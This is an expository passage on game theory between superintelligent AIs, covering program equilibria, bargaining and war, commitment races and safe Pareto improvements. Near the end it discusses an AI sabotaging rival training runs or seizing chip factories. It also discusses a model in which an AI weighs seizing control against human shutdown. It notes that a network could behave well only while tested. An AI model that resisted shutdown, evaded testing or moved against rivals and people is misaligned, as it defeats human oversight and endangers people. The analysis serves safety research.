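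PrudentBot has to run that test in PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. To show that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot must show that FairBot will find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. No such proof exists if PA is consistent, but PA cannot prove its own consistency.

The table gives the row program's move and then the column program's. The last column is the total the row program earns from one game against each of the five programs.

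| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C | C, D | C, D | C, C | C, D | 6 |
| DefectBot | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D | 9 |
| CliqueBot | D, C | D, D | C, C | D, D | D, D | 11 |
| FairBot | C, C | D, D | D, D | C, C | C, C | 11 |
| PrudentBot | D, C | D, D | D, D | C, C | C, C | 13 |

PrudentBot comes first here, but no program does best against every opponent. For any program X, somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot earns 3 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot earns 1.

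PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, which fits Yudkowsky's prediction about humans. People who could not read an AI's code would have to decide on other grounds whether to cooperate, and an AI that followed PrudentBot's rule would have no reason to cooperate with them in either case. Barasz and colleagues defend the rule with the example of a person who has a cold. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends.

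### Programs with limited time

FairBot and PrudentBot, as defined in 2014, can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch limited FairBot to proofs of at most k characters and proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about programs with limit k. Suppose the axioms prove □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, where f(k) is a proof length that grows fast enough with k. Then p(k) is provable for every k above some threshold. Two limited FairBots therefore cooperate when k is large enough.

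The two programs can have different limits. Critch proved that programs in a wide class will cooperate if each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and if both limits exceed some threshold. An AI could therefore cooperate in this way with a rival that had far less computing power, as long as the rival had enough to find the proof.

Trying every string of symbols in turn would take far too long, since an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 strings of 100 characters. But the theorem holds whatever order the programs search in. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, note that if both programs start with the known proof that they cooperate, they will finish in a fraction of a second. Search time is therefore a small problem if the programs' designers wanted them to cooperate, but a much larger one otherwise.

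PrudentBot may stop cooperating when proofs are limited in length. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) built a version that limits all proofs to k characters, and checked their results with the proof checker Lean. To cooperate, this PrudentBot must prove that its opponent will find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. A proof that no proof of k characters exists may itself need more than k characters, and how long it must be is an open problem in logic. If it fits within the limit, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and otherwise it defects against both.

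A program can also simulate its opponent instead of proving things about it. If two programs each begin by simulating the other, neither ever finishes. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld solved this with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε without simulating anything, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another inside it, but eventually one program cooperates without simulating, and the others copy that move in turn. With ε = 5%, the chain is 20 programs long on average. An opponent that always defects earns 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, well below the 3 it would get by cooperating.

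This method needs no proofs, but it works badly with more than two players. With three, each program has two others to simulate, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, and their number grows out of control if ε is below one half. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls this a hydra. With 20 superintelligences and ε = 5%, each simulation would start about 18 more.

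### Friendly programs that fight

Reading each other's code can also cause conflict. Critch and colleagues compare the limited FairBot, which they call DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), with its mirror image, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). For large k, two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems the kinder of the two programs and never defects against a program that cooperates with it. If there is a proof that both will defect, each finds it and defects, and Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists. By the same reasoning, two DUPOCs cooperate. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do, around 95% predicted that they would defect.

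CUPOD can switch from cooperating to defecting when it is able to search longer proofs. With a limit of ten characters, it cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof of DefectBot's defection is that short. With a limit of a billion, it finds the proof and defects. Two AIs that kept the peace only because neither could predict the other might likewise start to fight once they understood each other better. Critch and colleagues advise institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings to adopt DUPOC's rule first.

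Specialists have made mistakes here too. In 2022 Critch and colleagues described DIMCID, a program meant to avoid exploitation by defecting if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". They stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every opponent when its proof search has a large enough limit. If DIMCID defects, then "I cooperate" is false, and in logic an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true. A proof that DIMCID will defect therefore also proves the "if" statement, which makes DIMCID defect. Löb's theorem again implies that such a proof exists, so DIMCID defects.

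They also settled what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, which Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping C and D throughout the code of either program turns it into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. No program can exploit DUPOC, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, which would leave a designer who chose CUPOD because it looked peaceful with a payoff of 0.

### What the theorems assume

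These results apply to real AIs only if each program sees its opponent's true code, that code is what runs, and the players know the payoffs. Barasz and colleagues asked whether their work implied that sufficiently intelligent agents would cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". They called the perfectly reliable exchange of code notably artificial.

Anyone who has a copy of a neural network can read all of its code, which consists of a short program and a very long list of numbers called weights. But FairBot needs to prove what the code will do, and nobody knows how to prove much about the behaviour of a network with hundreds of billions of weights. Running the network on a particular input shows what it does with that input, but here the input includes a rival whose move depends on what it concludes about the network. Running one network therefore means running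 the other, which leads back to the regress. FairBot avoids this because its code contains an explicit rule to cooperate if it finds a proof that the other agent will cooperate, and a trained network's weights contain no such rule.

Critch and colleagues think the results may extend to AIs that do not reason by formal proof. In their view, an AI mainly needs to be able to derive beliefs from other beliefs and to reason about those derivations and how much computation they take, and a generally intelligent AI should be able to do both. They also proved a result about programs that act at random. If each program cooperates with probability q when it proves that the other cooperates with probability at least q, then for large k both cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time, or 90% if q is 95%. But these programs still rely on proofs, so what they conclude about each other is true. A network that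 was merely confident about its rival could be wrong, and the rival might have designed itself to cause the mistake.

Programs can sometimes cooperate with only partial knowledge of their opponent. Duclaux and colleagues tested eight simple programs, each of which had a list of the eight possible opponents but received only a noisy signal of which one it faced. Each program cooperated if the probability that its opponent deserved cooperation was high enough. When the required probability was 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, but full cooperation became possible at 48%. Programs that required certainty could cooperate only with a perfect signal.

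However, they also proved that partial knowledge makes no difference if each player can swap its program for one that looks the same to its rival but makes a different move. The stable outcomes are then the same as in the ordinary game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both sides defect. This is a serious problem for neural networks, because an AI that tests a rival on a million inputs still can't be certain how it will respond to the next one, and a network that can recognise a test can behave well until the test is over.

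The theorems assume that the visible code is the code that runs. This assumption fails for any software on a rival's own computers, including neural networks. A superintelligence could send FairBot's code to its rival and run DefectBot instead. The theorems don't show how to check which code is running, and that check would be a large part of verifying any peace agreement.

Not knowing the payoffs matters less. FairBot's code doesn't use them, so two FairBots cooperate whatever the payoffs are. But the payoffs do matter when the AIs choose which program to submit. If an AI cannot read its rival's goals from the rival's weights, it cannot be sure that the rival has anything to gain from cooperating. An AI that submitted FairBot would still be safe from exploitation, but the two might still fight.

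Superintelligences might avoid some of these problems if each wrote a short, readable program to negotiate for it. Their own networks could then stay private and incomprehensible. A commenter on *summary of and thoughts on the hotz yudkowsky debate* suggested this, and conceded its main weakness, that the AIs would still need some reason to honor the deal. The readable programs would solve the prisoner's dilemma between the negotiators, but the AIs would still face their own, because an AI could send a negotiator that contains no information about its real plans, accept the deal, and break it later.

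### Many equilibria, fair and unfair

Even if all the assumptions held, the theorems would not imply peace. Two DefectBots also form a program equilibrium, because an AI that switched to any other program would still face defection. More generally, every stable pair of moves in the ordinary game remains stable when the players submit programs.

Programs can also sustain an unequal deal. Suppose that A's program defects half the time, B's always cooperates, and each defects every time if the other's code differs at all from the expected code. A then averages 4 and B averages 1.5. Any other program would get B at most 1, so B has no reason to change. The roles can also be reversed, and other programs give each side 3. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee for itself. The theorems do not show which of these outcomes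 two AIs would choose, and the AIs could fight over the choice. Barasz and colleagues list this among their open problems, and suspect that three agents would find it harder to divide a prize than two would to cooperate.

There is some evidence that cooperation tends to win among programs that compete over many rounds. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of their eight programs, which had full access to each other's code. Programs that earned more became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. In a variant with ten programs, 97.5% of populations did. But a few superintelligences deciding whether to go to war might not get many rounds to learn from.

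### The debate with George Hotz

In August 2023 Yudkowsky debated George Hotz, a programmer first known as a hacker, on YouTube. Hotz asked why a future war would set machines against humans, when humans have always fought one another. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently intelligent minds would coordinate to avoid fighting. Late in the debate, Hotz called this the crux of their disagreement. He said that AIs could never provably cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, so they would betray each other forever, and he thought this was good news. Yudkowsky replied that superintelligences would badly want a solution and would be clever enough to find one.

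Hotz was 99% sure that the problem has no solution in the real world for two complex systems with limited time. He knew of the 2014 results but thought they did not apply to programs in general. In his view, AIs will always be huge, inscrutable arrays of numbers that cannot prove such things about each other. He added that his source code is the last thing he would give someone he was negotiating with.

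This is wrong as a claim about mathematics. Hotz said the aim of the game is to persuade your opponent to cooperate while you defect, but nobody can do that to FairBot. Critch had also proved, seven years before the debate, that limited time does not rule out cooperation. Hotz was right that no method can predict what every possible program will do, but two AIs that want a deal need to understand only each other, and each has a reason to make itself, or at least its negotiator, easy to read. Critch and colleagues point out that DUPOC encourages this, because it defects against any program whose cooperation it cannot prove, even one that would have cooperated.

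Hotz has a stronger case about real AIs. No theorem shows that two large neural networks can cooperate in this way, and the leading AIs are still large neural networks. Yudkowsky doubted that superintelligences would be built like that, though he granted that anything they built might look inscrutable to a human. He predicts that they will find a way to make their promises checkable. This is reasonable, since they would have much to gain and would be better than people at this research, but it does not follow from the theorems. Hotz's reluctance to show his code is also sensible, because a rival that knows how a system works can look for ways to attack it.

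Even if provable cooperation were impossible, superintelligences might keep the peace for the same reasons countries do, if they could agree on terms. Countries cannot read one another's intentions or prove how others will behave, yet most of them are at peace most of the time because they deal with each other repeatedly and know that war is expensive.

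## Why capable agents might still fail to agree

Countries sometimes go to war even though both sides know beforehand how destructive it will be. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what could stop two rational governments from agreeing on a settlement instead of fighting. He treated each government as a single agent with consistent aims, which describes most governments only roughly and may describe a superintelligence better.

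### The bargaining range

Suppose two AIs, A and B, both want a prize worth 1, such as the Sun's energy. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a share d of the prize. The winner would take what is left, so A can expect p(1 − d) from fighting and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Suppose a deal would instead give A a share s and B the rest.

- A prefers the deal to war if s > p(1 − d).
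- B prefers the deal to war if 1 − s > (1 − p)(1 − d), which rearranges to s < p(1 − d) + d.

Both AIs do better under any deal between these two limits than they would by fighting. The gap between the limits is the bargaining range, and its width is d, the share that war would destroy. If p is 0.6 and d is 0.1, A expects 0.54 from a war and B expects 0.36. Together they expect 0.90, so settling gives them another 0.10 to share. Any deal that gives A between 0.54 and 0.64 is better for both.

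The width does not depend on p. If A were almost sure to win, with p at 0.95, the range would run from 0.855 to 0.955. B would get much less, but A would still have a reason to settle.

Fearon used this result to reject several familiar explanations of war, including that countries fight because no world government stops them and that each side expects to gain more than it loses. Both can be true even when some deal would leave both sides better off than war, so neither explains why they fail to reach one. He found only a few explanations that do: private information that each side has reason to misrepresent, promises that cannot be made binding, and perhaps goods that cannot be divided.

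### Private information

Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.5. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize (d = 0.1), A expects 0.72 from a war and will not take less. B expects 0.45, so it will let A have at most 0.55, and no deal satisfies both. With these estimates, a deal exists only if war would destroy more than about 23% of the prize.

Russia and Japan were in this position in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about the Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. Russia refused to make real concessions because it thought Japan was weak. Japan could not correct this mistake by announcing its strength, because Russia would have had no reason to believe the announcement, and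 hard evidence would have helped Russia prepare.

Superintelligence would remove some of these disagreements. Fearon cites the economist John Harsanyi's argument that two fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. Human analysts can disagree about the same facts because wars are too complicated for them to predict accurately, and superintelligences should make fewer mistakes of that kind. They should also learn from each other's behaviour. If B refuses an offer that A considers generous, A should consider that B may know something it doesn't.

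However, B would also refuse if it were bluffing. Fearon proved that in a simple version of this game, A learns nothing from messages that B can send without expense or risk, because B does best to send whichever message leads A to demand least, whatever B's real strength. A learns more from signals that involve expense or risk, such as moving troops to a border. But signals that only a determined side would send often raise the risk of war.

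War is possible even if both sides agree on the odds of winning. Suppose A and B both want something worth 1, and both know A would win a war over it 60% of the time. War would do 0.05 of damage to A and either 0.02 or 0.30 to B, and A thinks the two amounts for B are equally likely. A can demand just under 0.62, which B will accept in either case, or just under 0.90, which B will accept only if the damage to it would be 0.30. If B fights, A can expect 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. The larger demand is worth about 0.725 to A on average, which is more than the smaller one, so A makes it and runs an even chance of war. A more intelligent A with the same information would make the same choice.

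Secrets of this kind would probably be common among AIs. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a conflict between people and AIs of roughly human ability. He expects disagreements about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the weapons would be new, and AIs and humans may analyse the same information differently. Two superintelligences might analyse it more similarly, but they too would have no earlier wars to learn from. Some of their best weapons would also lose their value once revealed. If A has found a flaw in the software that runs B's data centres, it cannot prove this without letting B repair the flaw.

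The AIs might build a referee that both trust, give it all their secrets, and have it announce only the value of p. They would then need to check that the referee leaks nothing and that neither side has withheld anything.

### Indivisible goods and promises that do not bind

When two sides quarrel over something they cannot share, there may be no deal inside the bargaining range. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and the throne could not be divided. Fearon thought that this problem explained few wars, because the side that gives way can receive something else in return, as France did when it sold Louisiana to the United States and Russia did when it sold Alaska. The two sides can also hold a lottery, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to share out construction contracts without a war between families. With p at 0.6 and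 d at 0.1, a lottery that gives A the whole prize 60% of the time is worth 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B, compared with 0.54 and 0.36 from fighting.

Governments often reject such arrangements for political reasons. In Fearon's example, nobody would have accepted two kings of Spain who took turns. Superintelligences would have no voters or national traditions to satisfy, and they would have much to trade, so indivisible goods should be less of an obstacle to agreement between them.

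The lottery works only if the loser accepts the result. If B loses, it gets nothing, but it could still expect 0.36 from a war. Powell (2006) therefore argues that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war, and that the real obstacle is a commitment problem, in which one side will later have a reason to break the deal and cannot bind itself to keep it.

Intelligence does little to remove commitment problems. A more intelligent AI still has the same reason to break its promise, and its rival is more likely to see this in advance. Fearon traces preventive wars to the same cause, since a country growing stronger cannot guarantee how it will use its future strength. An AI might escape the problem if it could bind itself, as programs do when they read each other's code, but that ability is separate from intelligence.

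### Attitudes to risk

These calculations assume that an AI's utility grows in proportion to its resources, so twice the energy is worth twice as much. That assumption fits an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Another AI might value half the universe almost as much as all of it, because half is enough for nearly everything it wants to do. In Fearon's model, such an AI would settle much more readily.

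Suppose each AI's utility is the square root of its share, so that half the prize is worth about 71% as much as all of it. A's expected utility from war is then p√(1 − d), and it will accept any share s greater than p²(1 − d). With p at 0.6 and d at 0.1, the bargaining range runs from 0.324 to 0.856, more than five times as wide as before. Two AIs like this can reach a deal even when A thinks its chance of winning is 0.8 and B thinks A's chance is 0.5, because both would prefer any share for A between 0.576 and 0.775 to war.

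An AI that got 99% of its maximum utility from half the universe would be even more cautious. If losing a war would leave it with nothing, it would fight for the other half only if it was more than 99% sure of winning.

Some goals make compromise harder. Suppose that A and B each have a single project that needs 70% of the energy, and that any smaller share is useless to them. No division satisfies both, so each would rather gamble on winning enough than settle for half. Fearon compares a leader with a taste for such gambles to a compulsive gambler, and names Hitler as a possible example. But even these AIs would prefer a lottery to a war, because a lottery can give each the same chance of winning as a war would, without destroying anything. Their willingness to gamble leads to war only if they cannot trust each other to honour the result of the lottery.

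Nobody knows which of these attitudes a superintelligence would have, since developers do not write an AI's utility function. Even cautious AIs might quarrel, because a wide bargaining range also gives them more to argue over, with A wanting the top of the range and B the bottom.

### Commitment races

In the game of Chicken, two drivers, A and B, speed towards each other, and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. Each cell gives A's utility, then B's.

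| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| A swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Each driver's best move depends on what the other does, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. If A throws its steering wheel out of the window and B sees this, B does best to swerve, and A gets 5. B could have done the same to A, so each has a reason to commit first. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

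Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, warned that superintelligences could get caught in a race to make commitments first. He was describing agents that consider only the future consequences of their actions. Such agents will threaten anyone who is likely to give in. They will also usually give in to a credible threat themselves, because resisting would have worse consequences. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the other does.

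Which AI counts as committing first depends on what each knows when it commits, not on when it commits. An AI that studies its rival may discover that the rival has already committed, and then has to adapt. This gives it a reason to commit before studying its rival, when it knows least about the consequences.

Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think about game theory for a while and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than a formula called the Nash bargaining solution allows, while the other uses a different formula, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they cannot avoid a war.

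Even a small difference between the two formulas can prevent agreement. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize and get nothing if they fail to agree. A's utility is the square root of its share, and B's is equal to its share. Nash's formula picks the division with the highest product of the two utilities, which gives A 33% of the prize. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each side the same fraction of the highest utility it could get, which gives A 38%. If A has bound itself to fight unless it gets at least 38%, and B has bound itself to fight anyone who demands more than 33%, both end up with nothing.

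Incompatible demands can also arise because AIs take time to verify each other's actions. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies conflict between AIs, gives an example in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Two AIs each build a successor that must demand 60% of a resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. By the time they find out, their demands add up to 120%. One suggested remedy is a compulsory waiting period in which either side can withdraw, but the AIs would have to agree to that rule before making commitments.

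Reading each other's code does not prevent such clashes. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their owners. Of the three possible times, one is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 and 3, and the last is worth 1 to each. Failing to meet is worth 0 to both. Each assistant expects the other's program to give way to any program that insists on a single time, so each submits a program that insists on its own owner's favourite, and no meeting takes place. The programs can read each other perfectly, but the assistants had to choose them beforehand.

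Kokotajlo answered the objection that a superintelligence would not be so foolish by arguing that an AI might bind itself early in its development, before it was wise enough to see the danger. He also argued that threats could be a bigger problem for AIs than for people, partly because an AI can make a threat binding by altering its own code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she could not have made herself do it. Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem was serious, and he later said that he expected AIs to handle it better than people do, perhaps with an occasional fight.

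The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* introduces a 2022 series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni. It argues that AIs would fight costly wars only if at least one of two conditions held. The first is that there is no outcome they all prefer to conflict. AIs with exactly opposite goals would meet this condition, and so might an AI that valued a rival's suffering for its own sake. The second is that AIs capable enough to fight such a war are not capable enough to avoid it. This covers AIs that want a deal but fail to get one because of secrets, broken promises or rash commitments.

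Yudkowsky in effect denies that superintelligences would meet either condition. He may be right about mature ones, but an AI might learn to build devastating weapons before it learns to make promises that others can check. Its developers might also have built rash commitments into it.

### Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to a rival that seems committed. *Ultimatum Game*, a page about his work on decision theory, uses a well-known experiment to explain the response he recommends instead. A Proposer offers to split $10 with a Responder. If the Responder refuses, neither gets anything.

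A Responder that considers only the consequences will accept $1, so a Proposer that knows this will offer $1. A Responder that refuses anything below $5 can't be exploited this way, but it gets nothing from a Proposer that honestly believes $4.99 is fair. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept unfair offers sometimes, but rarely enough that the Proposer earns less from them than from a fair offer. If the fair split is $5 each and the Proposer wants to keep $6, the Responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so the Proposer gets slightly less than $5 on average.

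| Proposer tries to keep | Responder accepts just under | Proposer's average is just under | Responder's average is just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (fair) | always accepts | exactly 5 | exactly 5 |
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 |

The Proposer cannot do better by committing early to keeping 6, because the Responder applies the same rule no matter when the Proposer commits. In Chicken, if the fair outcome is 3 each and B has thrown out its steering wheel, A should swerve with a probability just under 6/7, so that B averages slightly less than the 3 it would have got by cooperating.

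People behave somewhat like this. In one experiment, Responders accepted 79% of offers of $4, 45% of offers of $3 and 20% of offers of $1, so a Proposer who offered $3 would have made $3.15 on average. These Responders refused more often than Yudkowsky's rule requires. Most Proposers in such experiments offer at least $4.

The rule works less well when the alternative to a deal is a war that leaves the Proposer with something. Suppose A and B are equally strong, an equal split is fair, and war would destroy 10% of the prize. Each can expect 45% of the prize from a war. If B demands 52%, A has to refuse often enough to bring B's average down to 50%, so A can accept at most 71% of the time. A dispute over two percentage points would then lead to war 29% of the time.

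Honest disagreement about fairness is therefore dangerous. In the example with the two bargaining formulas, B would accept A's demand for 38% about 93% of the time, and both would get nothing the other 7% of the time. This is far better than certain war, but it is still a high risk of ruin for two sides acting in good faith.

Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) contains an earlier version without random refusals. An agent may accept a deal it considers unfair as long as both sides get less than they would have got from the deal it considers fair. Suppose A and B get 8 each if they fail to agree. A thinks 12 each is fair, while B thinks 11 for A and 13 for B is fair. A should refuse B's proposal, because accepting it would reward B for a self-serving standard. But A can accept a deal that gives A 10 and B 11. B then gets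 less than the 12 it would have got under A's standard, and the two still avoid a fight.

That deal wastes 3 of the 24 available points. In the comments, Stuart Armstrong suggested that each side should get what the other considers its fair share, which gives A 11 and B 12 and wastes only 1 point. Other readers pointed out that each side would then decide only what the other gets, so a spiteful agent could set its rival's share very low without reducing its own.

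These rules specify how an agent should act on its idea of fairness, but not what is fair. Yudkowsky's post assumes a "magical" definition of the fair outcome, partly because utilities have no common unit for comparing one agent's gains with another's. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) treats the idea more formally, with each player starting from its own set of outcomes it considers fair. The *Ultimatum Game* page says that nobody has derived the rule from more basic principles. The losses are small if superintelligences have nearly the same standards, and grow as their standards diverge.

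### Ignoring threats

Yudkowsky's 2013 definition of an agent that cannot be exploited also rules out giving in to blackmail. If an agent never gives in, a rival that can predict this gains nothing by making a threat and would only lose something by carrying it out. A policy of refusal can therefore protect the agent from most threats without any being carried out.

Agents may find it difficult to tell blackmail from an honest warning. Suppose that A holds 40% of the prize and could expect 54% from a war. It tells B that it will fight unless it gets at least 54%. This is an honest warning, because A expects more from war than it has now and would attack even if it knew that B would refuse. If B ignores the warning, there will be a war. But if A could expect only 30% from fighting, the same message would be blackmail, and B would be right to ignore it. To tell which it is, B has to know how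 strong A is and how much A would lose in a war, and A may be hiding this information.

A rival may also have committed itself before it knew B's policy. In the discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a defender of Yudkowsky's approach argued that it isn't rational to commit to threatening an agent that follows that approach. Its author replied that this is true only once the threatener knows which agent it is facing. Before that, it might reasonably expect most agents to give in, commit to the threat, and then meet one that doesn't. A took the same kind of gamble when it did not know B's costs.

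In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, another researcher, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, wrote that he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's rule for a single game into a general decision theory. He was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution existed, even in theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic problem he couldn't resolve, and said he had only been describing what a solution would have to look like.

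*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an AI could escape a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but he still hoped that the method would stop a small clash between commitments from growing into a disaster.

### Making disagreement less destructive

AIs that cannot agree on what is fair might still agree to make their conflicts less damaging. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, however they would have bargained otherwise.

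DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties that hold a lottery for a territory instead of fighting over it. Each side's chance of winning the lottery equals its chance of winning the war, so they must first agree on those chances. A and B could not, because A put its chance of winning at 0.8 and B put it at 0.5. A simulated war might remove the need to agree. A would expect 0.80 from the simulation instead of 0.72 from a real war, and B would expect 0.50 instead of 0.45, so both would accept. However, each would have to enter its real weapons and plans, including secret ones, and the loser would have to honour the result.

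*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how to improve the outcome of a game of Chicken without predicting who would swerve. In its version, player B can also concede, which gives player A 8 and B nothing. B would never concede without a payment, because swerving always gives it more. But the total of 8 is higher than the 6 that A and B share in any other outcome without a crash, so both could gain if A paid B to concede.

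Before playing, the AIs agree that each will write down "dare" or "swerve" and that the two words will decide what they do. If A writes "dare" and B writes "swerve", B concedes and A pays B 3. If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a 5/12 chance that they crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve.

| What they write | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
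| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the new game is strategically the same as the old one. Each AI should therefore write down what it would have done anyway, and the two don't have to agree on who would have backed down. Neither AI gets less than before, and a clash does much less harm.

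The agents have to agree on which improvement to use, since there are often several and each side may prefer a different one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on randomly generated games, 50,000 of each size, and found that improvements were available much more often if the players could pay each other. But payments also made it harder to choose among the improvements, because they gave the players more ways to divide the gains.

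DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem with programs that renegotiate. Each program works out what would happen if both sides followed their original plans. If the plans clash and both programs propose the same better outcome, they switch to it. Otherwise they keep their original plans. The two assistants could then replace their failed meeting with the time that is worth 1 to each owner. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without making someone else worse off. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player will be willing to renegotiate at least until it gets the lowest payoff it could have in any efficient outcome.

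For AIs dividing the universe, this guarantee may not be worth much. Giving everything to B is an efficient outcome, so A's lowest payoff from an efficient outcome may be nothing. The guarantee would then protect A only from results worse than getting nothing. The proof also assumes that the players can read each other's programs exactly and do not expect anyone to punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

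Another kind of safe Pareto improvement gives threats a harmless target. Suppose that A fears B will threaten to destroy its data centres. A alters itself so that it dislikes a radio signal just as much as it dislikes losing them. B can now threaten to broadcast the signal, which is easier to carry out and just as likely to make A give in. If the negotiations fail, B broadcasts the signal instead of destroying the data centres. The new dislike is called a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016, and notes that Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

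However, making conflict less harmful may lead an AI to demand more, because it would lose less if negotiations failed. A driver with full insurance similarly has less reason to be careful. The AI's rival may foresee this and refuse to take part. CLR's researchers are still trying to determine what an AI would have to show to reassure its rival.

They expect that advanced AIs would probably use safe Pareto improvements without any help, but worry that an early mistake could make this impossible. For example, a developer might strictly forbid its AI to change its goals without human approval, as a sensible precaution against the AI drifting away from what people want. But if a war between AIs had killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal, and its rivals would go on threatening what it really cared about.

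## Striking a rival before it grows

The deals described so far divide a prize between two sides whose relative strength stays the same. Superintelligences would probably grow at different speeds. A division that suits both today may suit only one of them next year. The AI that expects to fall behind can predict this, which gives it a reason to attack while it is still ahead.

A superintelligence with no rival could have a similar reason to strike. It might attack people or their computers to stop anyone from building another superintelligence. If a rival already existed, the AI could bargain with it and might accept a deal instead.

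### Stopping a second superintelligence from being built

People could do little to harm a superintelligence directly, but they might build another that could. MIRI writes that humans are a potential competitor to any superintelligence because, "if nothing else, we could threaten an ASI by building a second ASI". An AI with an easy way to remove all rivals for good would probably use it. Soares made the same point in *but why would the ai kill us* (2023), arguing that killing everyone would probably be easier than making everything the AI built strong enough to withstand whatever people made next.

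Neither text treats this as the main reason to expect extinction. Soares puts it second, after arguing that a superintelligence would consume the Sun's energy and the biosphere whether or not it feared anyone. MIRI adds that waste heat from the AI's factories could make the Earth uninhabitable even if people posed no threat.

A critic answered that an AI with far more computing power than people could assemble on Earth would not need to stop them from training rivals, since it could easily defeat anything they trained. Another participant agreed that the gap in resources would be enormous, but had no detailed picture of how minds of different ability would fight. The critic's point is strong once the AI has spread into space, but weaker in the AI's first months, when it would run in the same kind of data centres as its competitors. If the leading developers are only a few months apart, the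 second superintelligence would arrive in that period.

Promises from people would not reassure the AI much. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. OpenAI would call that a failure and build another AI, and if OpenAI stopped, Meta or a dozen start-ups would keep building them.

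But an AI could prevent a rival without killing everyone. It could sabotage other companies' training runs and take over the few factories that make advanced chips. Soares compares extermination with defending against every future AI, and leaves out these easier measures. An AI's fear of a second superintelligence is therefore a good reason to expect it to attack AI projects, but a weaker reason to expect extinction.

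Saklakov (2026) models a related decision in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. An AI under human control gains 1 unit of utility in each time step, and in each step people may permanently shut it down, with probability h. The AI can instead seize control immediately, which means giving up C units of utility but removes the risk of shutdown. It values a unit of utility one step later at γ times a unit now.

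- Staying under human control is worth 1 / (1 − γ(1 − h)).
- Seizing control is worth γ / (1 − γ) − C.

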